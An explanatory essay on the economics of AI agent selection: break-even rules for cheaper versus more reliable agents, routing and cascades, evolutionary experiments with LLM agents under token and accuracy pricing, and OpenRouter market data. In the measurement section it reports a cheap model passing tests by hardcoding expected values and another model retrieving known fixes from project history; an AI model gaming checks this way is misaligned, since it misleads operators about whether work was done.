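Being cheaper per task is not enough if the cheaper agent makes more mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that an agent completes a task correctly, *V* the value of a correct result, *L* the loss from an error and *c* the cost of an attempt. On average, each task is worth

payoff = pV − (1 − p)L − c

to the operator. The same expression can be written as V − (1 − p)(V + L) − c. Each failure costs V + L because the operator goes without a correct result and also suffers whatever damage the wrong one does. If agent A is more expensive and more reliable than agent B, subtracting one payoff from the other shows that B is the better choice when

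c(A) − c(B) > [p(A) − p(B)] × (V + L).

The saving has to exceed the fall in the success rate multiplied by the full cost of a failure.

Suppose agent A costs $2.00 per task and succeeds 95% of the time, agent B costs $0.40 and succeeds 85% of the time, and a correct result is worth $10. B saves $1.60 per task but fails on an extra 10% of tasks. If each failure also causes a further loss of L dollars, B is the better choice when 1.60 is greater than 0.10 × (10 + L), so L must be below $6.

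| Loss from an error | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $7.50 | $8.10 |
| $6 | $7.20 | $7.20 |
| $20 | $6.50 | $5.10 |

Dividing cost by success rate gives $2.11 per completed task for A and $0.47 for B. By this measure, B costs less than a quarter as much as A whatever L is, because the measure leaves out the damage from errors. It works well enough when failures are obvious and harmless and the operator can try again.

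Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, raise another objection to dividing cost by accuracy. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, so an agent with 50% accuracy needs two attempts on average. But an agent that cannot read a particular supplier's invoices may get them wrong every time. Zellinger and Thomson instead ask what a user would pay to avoid one mistake, which they call the price of error. In the notation used here, the price of error is V + L, and in the example B wins as long as that is below $16.

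They tested the idea on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Models that reason at length before answering made far fewer mistakes but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. They were still the better choice when a mistake cost more than about 20 cents. (The abstract gives a threshold of one cent.) The threshold is this low because each answer costs so little. For example, if spending an extra 5 cents per question prevents a mistake on one question in four, it is worthwhile when a mistake costs more than 20 cents. When Zellinger and Thomson also put a price on waiting, the reasoning models did worse because they were up to ten times slower. At $5 a minute, they were generally the better choice only if a mistake cost more than $10.

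Zellinger and Thomson conclude that a business automating meaningful human work should usually buy the most powerful model available, since mistakes will cost it much more than inference. That is good advice for questions that cost a few cents to answer, but it is less obviously right for agents that read millions of tokens per task, because a cheaper agent can save several dollars on each one. The rule is the same in both cases, but an operator has to use figures for the specific job.

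### When the buyer doesn't see or doesn't pay for errors

L is the hardest figure to estimate. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson multiply a typical malpractice payout of $500,000 by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit, which they put at about one in 1,500, and get $333 per error. This is roughly what an error costs the doctor or the insurer. It excludes the harm to misdiagnosed patients who never sue.

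An operator who bears only part of the loss will keep the cheaper agent too often. Suppose an error by agent A or B does $50 of damage, but the operator pays only a tenth of it. For the operator, L is then $5, just below the break-even point, so choosing B gains it 10 cents a task. But B makes an error on an extra 10% of tasks, which costs other people an additional $4.50 per task on average. If the operator had to pay for the whole loss, it would do better to choose A.

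Unnoticed errors have a similar effect. If a manager catches only half of each agent's failures and counts the rest as successes, the difference in success rates appears to be 5 percentage points instead of 10, and B appears to win whenever L is below $22. If she catches a quarter, B appears to win whenever L is below $54. If she catches none, both agents look perfect and she has no reason to pay more than $0.40. If the true loss is $20, she loses $1.40 per task by keeping B, while the agent budget shows a saving of $1.60.

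In both situations B spreads because of how the operator keeps accounts. B could therefore replace A across an industry without being good value, even for the companies using it.

### Routing and cascades

An operator can use more than one agent. A cascade tries a cheap model first and passes the task to a more expensive one if the answer looks unreliable. A router chooses a model for each task in advance. FrugalGPT, an early cascade from 2023, learned from examples when to accept an answer. RouteLLM later trained a router to predict which queries needed the stronger model.

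In a cascade of the two agents from the example, B attempts every task at $0.40, and A attempts the 15% that B fails, at $2.00 each. The average cost is $0.70 a task, about a third of the cost of using A alone. If A completes two thirds of the tasks that B fails, the cascade succeeds 95% of the time, as often as A alone. It then beats A however large the loss from an error, as long as some check catches all of B's failures and costs less than $1.30 a task.

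This arrangement favours the cheaper agent without eliminating the large model. For every 1,000 tasks, spending on A falls from $2,000 to $300, but that is still 43% of what the operator spends on the two agents, and the operator will still need A as long as there are tasks that B cannot do. Cheaper models will take over more of the work as they improve, but they are unlikely to take all of it while customers keep bringing harder tasks.

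Zettl and Gosmar (2026), in *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend*, gave 135 programming tasks to Claude Opus 5.5 and the much cheaper Haiku 5.5. Choosing the better model for each task with hindsight would have solved 94.3% of runs at half of Opus's cost per solved task. Real routers don't have hindsight, so this is an upper limit on what a router could achieve with those two models.

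Dividing each task among several models worked badly. A team of three copies of Opus, acting as planner, programmer and reviewer, cost 3.22 times as much as a single call to Opus and solved no more tasks. Using Haiku for the planning and reviewing cut the team's cost by 61%, but it still cost about a quarter more than the single call, and the team now solved fewer tasks.

Zettl and Gosmar's formula shows what went wrong. If passing work around multiplies the number of output tokens by α, and the cheap model's price is a fraction r of the strong one's, then the share of tokens that must come from the cheap model is at least

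(α − 1) / [α(1 − r)].

If the team uses twice as many tokens and the cheap model is a fifth of the price, the cheap model must do about 63% of the work for the team to break even. At that price, a team that uses more than five times as many tokens can't save money even if the cheap model does everything. Routing mistakes reduce the saving further. If the cheap model costs half as much as the strong one, and correcting a misrouted step costs twice as much as using the strong model from the start, one mistake in every three steps wipes out the saving. The formula counts only output, and Zettl and Gosmar warn that repeated input adds to the team's cost when prompts are long.

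A cascade also has to detect when the cheap model is wrong. In Zellinger and Thomson's tests, sending every question straight to the large model usually beat a cascade once an error cost more than 10 cents. The exception was a cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B, which did better than the large model alone at error costs of up to $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B was worse at mathematics than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B but better at judging its own answers. (It also graded all the answers, which may have biased the results slightly in its favour.) Selection in a cascade can therefore favour a cheap model that is better at detecting its own errors over one that makes fewer of them.

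The same approach works within a single model. Many models now have an effort setting that controls how long they reason. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* and found that on tasks a model could solve at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, the average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Starting at the lowest setting and moving up only after a verified failure solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. The models could not reliably choose the right setting from a task description.

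*How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) is an engineer's account of current practice. Mane sends planning and review to a frontier model, long documents to a rented open-weight model, and well-specified coding to a model running on a desktop machine. The desktop model handles most of the tokens, though most of the money goes to the paid models. Mane sorts work by kind, not difficulty. A step calls for judgment, and goes to the frontier model, if nobody can write down beforehand how to check the result. When reviewing, the frontier model reads only the finished change and the specification, because reading everything would use up the saving.

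### How the measurement can mislead

Temporary prices can change an agent's cost per solved task even when the agent works the same way. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark in which several agents operate computers and get in each other's way, reports that a limited-time price cut would lower the cost of testing one model from $2,165 to $1,725, and its cost per solved task from about $14.70 to $11.73. *Position* (2026), a paper that treats inference as the production of tokens from energy, finds that output from Chinese companies' models is 3 to 30 times cheaper than output from American ones. Possible reasons include subsidies and differences in quality, speed and infrastructure. An operator who records token counts as well as bills can recalculate the comparison when an offer ends.

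The software around a model can matter more than the choice of model. The three-role team built from Opus cost more than three times as much as Opus alone. In another multi-agent system cited in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, reviewing code took 59.4% of all tokens. Mane ran the same model on the same machine with three sets of serving software, and the fastest was roughly ten times as fast as the slowest. Settings that seem likely to save money can also raise the cost. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost more than four times as much. To compare two models fairly, an operator has to run them in the same software, and even then the result may not hold in other software.

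A cheap agent can look better than it is if it gets easier tasks. If a company already sends its simplest invoices to B, B's costs and error rate will be low partly for that reason. Giving both agents the same tasks, or assigning tasks at random, avoids this problem. Sorting tasks by apparent difficulty is a poor substitute. Bai and colleagues found that on 6.7% of the faults that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, agents used more tokens than they did on the average fault expected to take over an hour. The agents' forecasts of their own token use also correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use, and were usually too low.

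Finally, an agent can pass a test without completing the task. Mane set a task on which an honest agent would have reported a failing test. In 10 of 13 configurations, the cheap desktop model passed by writing the expected value directly into the code. An operator who trusted the test would have counted the task as completed at very low cost.

The bias can also favour heavier spending. In the software tasks that Sun and colleagues used, the correct fix was sometimes still in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at very high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at very high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. If each attempt cost the same as before, the cost per completed task would be about 31% higher than at the original success rate.

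## Testing selection in populations of language-model agents

The break-even rule covers one operator choosing between two agents. It does not show what happens to a population when successful agents are repeatedly copied with small changes. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, using groups of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions for money. When the market charged for tokens, the agents came to use about half as many, and by the end nine in ten of their answers were wrong.

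### A market in arithmetic

All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, or standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same question, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), and submitted a number. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. Under the accuracy rule, they paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer and nothing for tokens. Under the token rule, they paid 1 unit for each output token and no fine for wrong answers.

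An agent left the market when its balance fell below zero. To replace it, the experimenters' program picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round and had the model mutate that agent's prompt by rewriting it. The model could add or remove sentences and change the framing. Nobody told the agents or the rewriting model the payment rule, and the agents had no feedback or memory of earlier rounds, so no agent could have planned to save tokens.

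Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. They also ran a neutral version with no payments, in which mutated copies of randomly chosen agents replaced two other randomly chosen agents each round.

| Average, round 1 → round 25 | Token rule | Accuracy rule | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per question | 309 → 160 | 312 → 443 | 310 → 383 |
| Correct answers | 37% → 10% | 37% → 94% | 38% → 67% |
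| Tokens per correct answer | 835 → 1,600 | 843 → 471 | 816 → 572 |

The third row divides the first by the second to give the number of tokens used per correct answer. Charging for tokens nearly doubled this number, while the market in which tokens were free cut it by more than two fifths. Since a wrong answer doesn't complete the task, the token rule made the population less economical, contrary to the obvious reading of the experiment.

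The evolved prompts show how this came about. Under the token rule, they contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Under the accuracy rule, they included instructions to work step by step and to "Double-check your calculations". Multiplying five-digit numbers takes several steps. Pilgrim and colleagues had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so the model could work through those steps only in its output, and an agent whose prompt forbade this had to guess.

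### What each rule paid for

If *p* is the probability of a correct answer and *t* the number of output tokens, an agent's average profit per round was

- 100 − 500(1 − p) under the accuracy rule,
- 100 − t under the token rule.

At the start, the two markets penalised an average agent about equally. It lost 215 units a round under the accuracy rule because it was 37% accurate, and 209 under the token rule because it used 309 tokens. Under either rule, it would have been bankrupt after five rounds.

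Under the accuracy rule, an agent broke even when it got 80% of its answers right. Each extra percentage point of accuracy earned it 5 units a round, and using fewer tokens earned it nothing. At the final average accuracy of 94%, agents made a profit of 70 units a round, so bankruptcies had become rare and selection was weak. Over the whole experiment, this market replaced an average of only 0.74 agents a round.

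Under the token rule, an agent had to use no more than 100 tokens to break even. The final average was 160, so an average agent was still losing 60 units a round, though it would now last 17 rounds instead of 5. This market replaced 1.99 agents a round. Selection for shorter output was therefore still under way when the experiment stopped, and a longer run might have reduced token use further.

Each final population would have gone bankrupt in three rounds in the other's market. The accurate agents would have lost 343 units a round if they had been charged for their tokens, and the terse agents would have lost 350 if they had been charged for their errors.

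Under the token rule, an agent loses nothing by failing, so by the break-even rule any saving justifies any loss of accuracy. The same would be true if a manager never noticed errors. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that agents selected this way would struggle wherever buyers verify the work, but point out that in some fields nobody can check the answers, or nobody does.

### Separating selection from the habits of the mutating model

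In the neutral version, which had no payments, accuracy still rose to 67% and token use rose from 310 to 383, so the accuracy rule does not account for the whole rise in accuracy from 37% to 94%. The increases without payments probably occurred because a language model asked to vary a short prompt tends to elaborate it, and more elaborate prompts lead to more working. In the Price equation, this change falls under differences between successors and their predecessors, not under selection.

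Across ten runs, neither rise was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out a real drift, so they compared each market's final round with that of the neutral version. Accuracy was clearly higher under the accuracy rule, and both accuracy and token use were clearly lower under the token rule. Agents under the accuracy rule also used more tokens, finishing at 443 against 383 in the neutral version, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

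More than half of the extra 131 tokens under the accuracy rule could therefore have appeared without selection. The true share may be smaller, because the neutral version replaced nearly three times as many agents per round, giving mutation more chances to lengthen the prompts. Selection may well have favoured agents that wrote more, but this experiment can't show that it did.

For the token rule, comparing the agents with the neutral population makes the effect of selection look larger. At the end, they used 149 fewer tokens than at the start but 223 fewer than the neutral population, and their accuracy was 57 percentage points lower than in the neutral version. The comparison is also fairer for this rule, because the two versions replaced almost the same number of agents. An average of 6.7 of the 20 original prompts still had descendants at the end of a neutral run, compared with 1.3 under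 the token rule, where the whole population descended from a single prompt in eight runs out of ten. Any other traits of that prompt will have spread with it, so Pilgrim and colleagues treat each run, rather than each agent, as one observation.

Using a language model to mutate agents can also limit the variation available to selection. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model altered small programs 300 times in succession. Every valid change was accepted, so there was no selection. In 87% of these runs, more than 93% of the changes led back to a structure that had already appeared. Programs altered by a conventional operator, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, did not converge in this way. The wording of the instruction and the choice of model both affected how fast the programs converged.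 If prompts behave like programs in this respect, a population may settle on a few familiar styles even when another style would use less computation.

### How a price on tokens lowers accuracy

Nobody selected for wrong answers. Accuracy fell as a correlated response, and biologists have an equation for predicting such changes:

Δz = Gβ

Δz lists the change in the average of each trait over one generation. β lists the selection gradients, which measure how strongly each trait affects reproductive success. G is the genetic covariance matrix, a table showing how much inherited variation there is in each trait and how far the traits vary together. With two traits, the equation becomes

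change in tokens = G(tokens, tokens) × β(tokens) + G(tokens, accuracy) × β(accuracy)

change in accuracy = G(accuracy, tokens) × β(tokens) + G(accuracy, accuracy) × β(accuracy)

Under the token rule, agents earned nothing for accuracy, so β(accuracy) and the last term were both zero. β(tokens) was negative because agents that used more tokens went bankrupt sooner. If agents that write more are also more accurate, G(accuracy, tokens) is positive, and accuracy has to fall.

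Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between average token use and accuracy was 0.82. It was between 0.78 and 0.82 within each version of the experiment, so the payment rules did not create it. If both traits are measured in standard deviations and all the variation is inherited, the matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0.82 off it. A token price that lowers token use by 0.5 standard deviations in a generation then also lowers accuracy by 0.41 standard deviations.

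The market could hold accuracy steady by rewarding it with a β(accuracy) of 0.41. But this reward would also favour agents that write more, so token use would fall by only 0.16 standard deviations per generation instead of 0.5, a reduction two thirds smaller.

These figures are only a guide, because Pilgrim and colleagues measured how agents behaved but not how faithfully copies inherited that behaviour. The equation also assumes that inherited values follow a normal distribution, as *An Alternative to the Breeder’s and Lande’s Equations* stresses. That assumption must fail when accuracy is close to zero or 100%, because accuracy can't go beyond those limits.

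Biologists routinely use the equation for plants, but even there correlated traits sometimes change in the opposite direction from the one it predicts. Zu, Schiestl and colleagues (2020, *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*) used data from an experiment that bred tall and short lines of *Brassica rapa*, a relative of the turnip, selecting only for height and using randomly chosen plants as a control. Every other trait they measured was positively correlated with height. Most of the scent compounds changed as predicted, but the flowers became larger in the short lines and hardly changed in the tall ones.

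The correlation may also be much weaker in other kinds of work. When a coding agent uses its extra tokens to reopen the same files, as in the high-token attempts that Bai and colleagues recorded, penalising token use might remove waste without affecting accuracy.

### When copying has to work

In the arithmetic market, the experimenters' program did the copying, so a prompt could lose almost everything useful and still reproduce. Hintze also studied populations in which a model had to train its own offspring. Each of 100 very small models received 40 trillion arithmetic operations per generation. The model used some of these for its own training and the rest for offspring, each of which took 1 trillion.

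The first mutation to take over increased the computation used in training from 15.6 to 18.5 trillion operations. This reduced the number of offspring from 24 to 21, but 12 of those were exact copies of the parent, up from 2. Most inexact copies could not reproduce, so the mutated model left more working descendants. A second mutation then cut the computation to 14.5 trillion operations and raised the number of exact copies to 21 out of 25.

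In an earlier version, Hintze chose parents only by how little computation their training took. Eventually a mutant appeared that barely trained. It filled 99 of the 100 parental places in generation 17, and since its offspring could not reproduce, the population died out in generation 18. As under the token rule, selection favoured low resource use whether or not the product worked.

Agents can also become less efficient when they aren't selected for efficiency. In a lineage that Hintze selected only for its score on a simple game, a mutation doubled the computation needed to make a copy, from 11.5 to 23.1 trillion operations, and persisted.

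### Survival without successors

Other experiments have made agents pay to stay active but have left out some part of evolution. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, put together five small open-weight models, three with about 4 billion parameters (weights), one with 8 billion and one with 9 billion. In each of 30 rounds the agents exchanged recommendations, and each then attempted a multiple-choice question, gave energy to another agent or did nothing. A correct answer earned 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty, shared among the agents that solved the same question. Each call to a model cost

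C = k × T × S^α

where T is the number of tokens generated, S is the model's size in billions of parameters, k is 0.015 and α is 0.5. At these settings, 1,000 tokens cost 30 units for a 4-billion model and 45 for the 9-billion one. An agent that ran out of energy stopped until another gave it some.

Hansen and colleagues ran each version five times with different selections of questions. When they told each agent to maximise its own energy, the three smallest models stayed active throughout every run. Qwen3-8B lasted 14 rounds on average and Qwen3.5-9B about 5. When they told the agents to maximise the group's total instead, the small models gave energy to the large ones, which lasted longer but still ran out of energy in every run.

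Hansen and colleagues then removed the size penalty by setting α to zero, and no agent ran out of units. But this change also lowered the deduction for every model to 15 units per 1,000 tokens, half the small models' previous rate, so the result doesn't show that the penalty had eliminated the larger models. In the competitive version, Qwen3-8B then earned 1.74 units for each unit it spent, and Qwen3.5-9B earned 1.51. If every model had lost 30 units per 1,000 tokens and behaved the same way, those figures would have been 0.87 and 0.75, and both larger models would still have been running down their reserves. Their main handicap was that they wrote about twice as much as the small models.

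The agents also seem not to have adjusted their token use to the energy deducted per token. Dividing the total energy each one used by that deduction shows that Qwen3.5-9B generated about 10,000 tokens a round in the competitive version, whether it lost 45 units per 1,000 tokens or 15. None of the five changed its token use by more than about 6%. Their prompts stated the deduction per token and told them to maximise their energy, which is close to the situation in which Omohundro would expect an agent to cut waste. These models are small, and larger ones might respond differently.

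Agents in the Energy Society do not reproduce. When Qwen3.5-9B drops out, its place stays empty instead of going to a variant of a successful agent. The experiment tests which of five fixed agents can survive at a price the researchers chose, so it cannot show agents evolving to use less computation and energy. It also can't separate the effect of size from other differences between models, because it includes only one model at each of the larger sizes.

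In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents access to the open internet and a real budget, and an agent that ran out of money counted as dead. None earned enough to outlast a starting balance of $600, so from 9 May the researchers kept them going with an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June one agent made the project's first income by selling a book of its essays for $5. Early on, one agent had been waking every five minutes and using most of its daily budget just to go back to sleep. The clearest saving came from the researchers, who lengthened that interval. The agents left no copies, and the allowance rescued those that would have died, so there was no selection for economy.

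In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) describe a simulation in which agents can reproduce. It is modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures foraging on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay put and 150 to reproduce, but none to generate tokens, so longer reasoning uses no extra energy. Every agent also has the same system prompt, so there are no inherited differences in verbosity for selection to act on. Masumori and Ikegami did have to pay for the tokens, and the population grew so fast that they could afford to study reproduction only with the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini.

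### Designing a better test

The most useful next experiment would penalise both errors and tokens, as Pilgrim and colleagues suggest. In their results, the accurate population's 84-point lead in accuracy is worth 420 units per question when the penalty is 500 units per error. That population uses 283 more tokens per question than the terse one, so it has the advantage as long as the penalty per token is below about 1.5 units. Testing token penalties above and below that figure would show whether the population switches from one style to the other, or whether selection finds prompts that are both accurate and brief.

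The experimenters could also vary how many errors the market detects. At 1 unit per token, the terse agents would have the advantage if the market caught fewer than about two thirds of errors. However, with a payment of 100 per answer, adding the two charges together would bankrupt both populations within three rounds. The experimenters could avoid this by replacing the two least profitable agents every round, whatever their balances. This would also keep the replacement rate the same in every market and in the neutral version, so mutation would have equal opportunities in each.

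Experiments should let agents vary in their model, effort setting and tools as well as their prompt, since these give them other ways to save computation. A calculator would let an agent answer these arithmetic questions correctly in very few tokens, and the conflict between accuracy and token use might largely disappear. The market should then charge for everything the operator pays for, including the input tokens that Pilgrim and colleagues left free. Otherwise, an agent with a long prompt would look cheaper than it is.

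Harder tasks, such as repairing software, would make the results more relevant to agents in use. Software repair takes many steps, and using more tokens doesn't reliably lead to more success. Because an agent can pass a test by writing the expected answer into its code, the experiment should include a second set of tests that the market never uses to decide payment. Results on this set would show whether selection had improved the agents' work or only their ability to pass the paid tests.

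Finally, the neutral version needs enough runs to detect drift. Pilgrim and colleagues saw accuracy rise by 29 percentage points without selection, but with ten runs they could not distinguish the rise from chance. Repeating the neutral version with a different model doing the rewriting would also show whether the drift towards longer answers is specific to Claude Sonnet 4.6 or common to language models.

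## Reading the market for signs of selection

In the arithmetic market that Pilgrim and colleagues ran, the experimenters set the payment rule and could count the survivors. The real market has no such rulebook, and most of its records are private, so an investigator has to infer what buyers select for from prices, surveys and the few usage figures that companies publish. If buyers were selecting for economy, one would expect that

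- they move work from expensive models to cheaper ones that do it equally well,
- use of a model rises when its price falls and nothing else about it changes,
- developers release cheaper models of equal strength.

All of these signs have appeared to some extent since 2025. But they concern price, which is only a rough guide to computation, and total use has also grown very fast.

### The turn against heavy token use

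Early in 2026 some large companies were rewarding employees for using a lot of AI. O'Brien reports that Meta held an internal competition in token use, and that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that produce the tokens, said something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens. An employee rewarded this way gained nothing by picking a cheaper agent and might even have looked idle.

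*After the AI binge, companies balk at soaring bills* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by May, Meta's chief technology officer had told staff not to use AI tools just for the sake of it, and Uber's chief operating officer had said the company's AI spending was bringing no noticeable gain in productivity. Uber had reportedly spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months, and it then capped use. Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain told O'Brien that token costs at many of the big businesses her firm advises were doubling almost every other month, and costs that double every two months grow 64-fold in a year.

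AI firms were also moving from flat subscriptions to billing by use, according to Khaleej Times' *Cheaper AI is better* (2026). Under a flat subscription, an extra token costs the customer nothing, so an agent that uses fewer tokens has no advantage. When customers pay by use, that agent costs them less, which gives it an advantage even if their attitude to AI hasn't changed.

A spending cap does not necessarily select for cheaper agents. Suppose an employee may spend $200 a month and each task costs $2. She can drop her least useful tasks and do the other 100 with the same agent, which reduces consumption without replacing one agent with another. Or she can switch to an agent that costs 50 cents a task and do 400 tasks, so the cheaper agent spreads while spending stays at the limit. Journalists seldom report which happened.

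Caps were also far from universal. In one McKinsey survey cited by Business Standard, 93% of respondents had exceeded their AI budgets, while in another only a fifth said their organisations had limited AI use because of operating costs. American firms told the Atlanta Fed (2026) they expected to spend $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, up from $1,358 in 2025. They were trying to control the growth of their spending, but few were cutting it.

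### Shares on OpenRouter

The best public record of which models people use comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to more than 400 models through a single account. Switching models there takes little effort, so a preference for cheap ones should show up quickly. According to a note by the bank Citi, quoted in Khaleej Times, open-source models handled 34% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 and 65% in June. Because their weights are public, many companies can host the same model and compete on price. Citi found Chinese models selling for as little as 18 cents per million tokens, while the top models cost $4 on average.

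Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, gives estimates of weekly use in trillions of tokens:

| Week beginning | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | All other models | Share of the four laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

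In the first half of 2026, use of the four laboratories' closed models on OpenRouter almost tripled, while use of all other models there grew nearly sixteenfold. Selection was clearly occurring, since one group spread much faster than the other even though both grew, but it is harder to say what that selection favoured.

Open models are not always the economical choice. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. It attributes the fall to closed models from xAI, especially Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI promoted as a fast and cheap model for programmers. Some of the decline may therefore have come from users choosing more economical models. People also choose open models for other reasons, such as being able to modify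 them. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that more than half of open-model use was for roleplay and storytelling.

Measuring market share in tokens also overstates how much work wordy models do. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model released in July 2026, wrote about 130 million tokens on a standard set of evaluations, while the median model wrote 63 million. Suppose buyers give 40% of tasks to one model and 60% to another, and the first uses twice as many tokens per task. The first model does 40% of the work but accounts for 57% of the tokens. A rise in a model's share of tokens may therefore reflect greater token use per task rather than more buyers choosing it.

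By a rough calculation, most spending was still going to the four laboratories' more expensive models in July, although most tokens were going to other models. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter between May and September 2025 that put the average price per million tokens at $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. If those prices still held in 2026, and all the tokens outside the four laboratories cost the open price, the laboratories' share of spending fell from 93% in January to 70% in July. On the same assumptions, the average price of a token fell by half, but weekly spending almost quadrupled, from about $9 million to $35 million.

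Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) estimate in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* that OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI tokens, and they think its users are more technically sophisticated than most. Many large customers buy directly from a laboratory. If a company keeps its contract with Anthropic and opens an OpenRouter account for some cheap extra work, it raises the open share on OpenRouter without replacing anything.

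### How buyers respond to price

Economists measure how use responds to price with an elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. This is hard to estimate for AI models because better models usually cost more, so a simple comparison of price and use mixes the effect of price with the effect of quality.

Aubakirova and colleagues made such a comparison across the models on OpenRouter, using data up to November 2025. Models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more, an elasticity of about 0.06. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 38 times as much per token as the small open model Qwen 2 7B and processed about 9,000 times as many tokens. Buyers may still care about price, because Qwen 2 7B can't do much of the work that people give to Claude and so isn't a cheaper alternative for that work.

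Demirer and colleagues held quality constant by comparing companies that hosted the same open model. With 32,539 daily observations, they estimated that a host charging 1% less handled 1.11% more tokens, with a margin of error from about 0.7% to 1.5%. Buyers therefore respond when one host undercuts another, though some of the response comes from OpenRouter's software, which takes price into account when users let it choose the host.

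This is good evidence of selection for low prices but much weaker evidence of selection for using less computation or energy. All the hosts run the same model, so switching to a cheaper host saves computation or energy only if that host runs the model more efficiently. The figure also doesn't show how total demand responds to price. If a host cuts its price by 10% and takes all its new business from rivals, use of the model on that host rises but total use stays the same.

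The most important comparison here is between different models of equal capability. Demirer and colleagues found that open models were 87% cheaper than closed ones with the same benchmark score, yet they processed a minority of tokens throughout 2025. Either the benchmarks missed something buyers cared about, or buyers were giving up large savings, or both. On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the others gave over 90% of their work to one. A cheaper model may therefore fail to displace an expensive one because firms never try it.

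When prices fell in 2025, many buyers selected more capable models at a similar price instead of paying less. The average price paid per token on OpenRouter stayed roughly constant that year, while the median capability score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its usage grew by almost as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell, while rivals such as GPT-4o were hardly affected.

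Most work went to models weaker than the best available. In December 2025, nine tenths of tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less, when the best scored above 0.7. Users paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimisation and $0.17 for translation. The break-even rule predicts such a difference if a stronger model prevents few additional costly mistakes in translation. But the price data don't include the value of a correct result or the loss from an error, so they can't confirm this explanation.

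### Cheaper models of similar strength

DeepSeek R1, an open model from a Chinese laboratory, is the clearest case of a capable model released at a low price. When it appeared in January 2025, it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science at about a twenty-seventh of the price per token. Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, offered a smaller saving. It scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis index, and running the whole set of evaluations cost $2,437, about 35% less than with Opus. It was also the slowest of the six models that Taboga compared, so some buyers would have had to accept slower responses to get the lower price.

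Developers have kept making both cheap and expensive models, which suggests that selection does not favour economy alone. Within days of Kimi K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it to lead the index, and Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and efficient model. Most large laboratories now sell a range of models at different prices. Users give routine work to the cheap models and difficult work to the expensive ones, so both kinds can coexist, much as two species can if they eat different food.

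American companies have also released open models, including some small enough for a personal computer. Taboga compares this with the software companies that adopted free software in the 1990s and made money from related services. A company that rents out data centres has a reason to give away an efficient model, even if it earns nothing from the model itself.

Some cheap models may get part of their ability from expensive ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use for distillation. The claims remain contested. If they are true, the low price of these companies' models doesn't reflect all the computation that went into producing them, and the models depend on expensive ones much as the parasites in Tierra depended on their hosts.

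### Trust, lock-in and the fate of companies

Many organisations can't simply buy the cheapest capable model. A bank or hospital may need a supplier that it can hold legally responsible and that has documented rules for handling data. Chinese models face further resistance because Chinese law can require companies to cooperate with the state's intelligence services. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech state administration adopted a similar restriction that July. In these markets, low use of cheap Chinese models may be a poor measure of how much buyers care about cost.

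Moving work also takes effort, because staff have to reconnect tools, rewrite prompts and repeat their tests. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that cached text and other stored records can tie a customer to one provider. Caching cuts the bill, but a customer who leaves would have to build up the stored material again elsewhere, so leaving can become harder even as token prices fall. About 40% of the early users who took up Claude Sonnet 4 on OpenRouter in May 2025 were still using it five months later.

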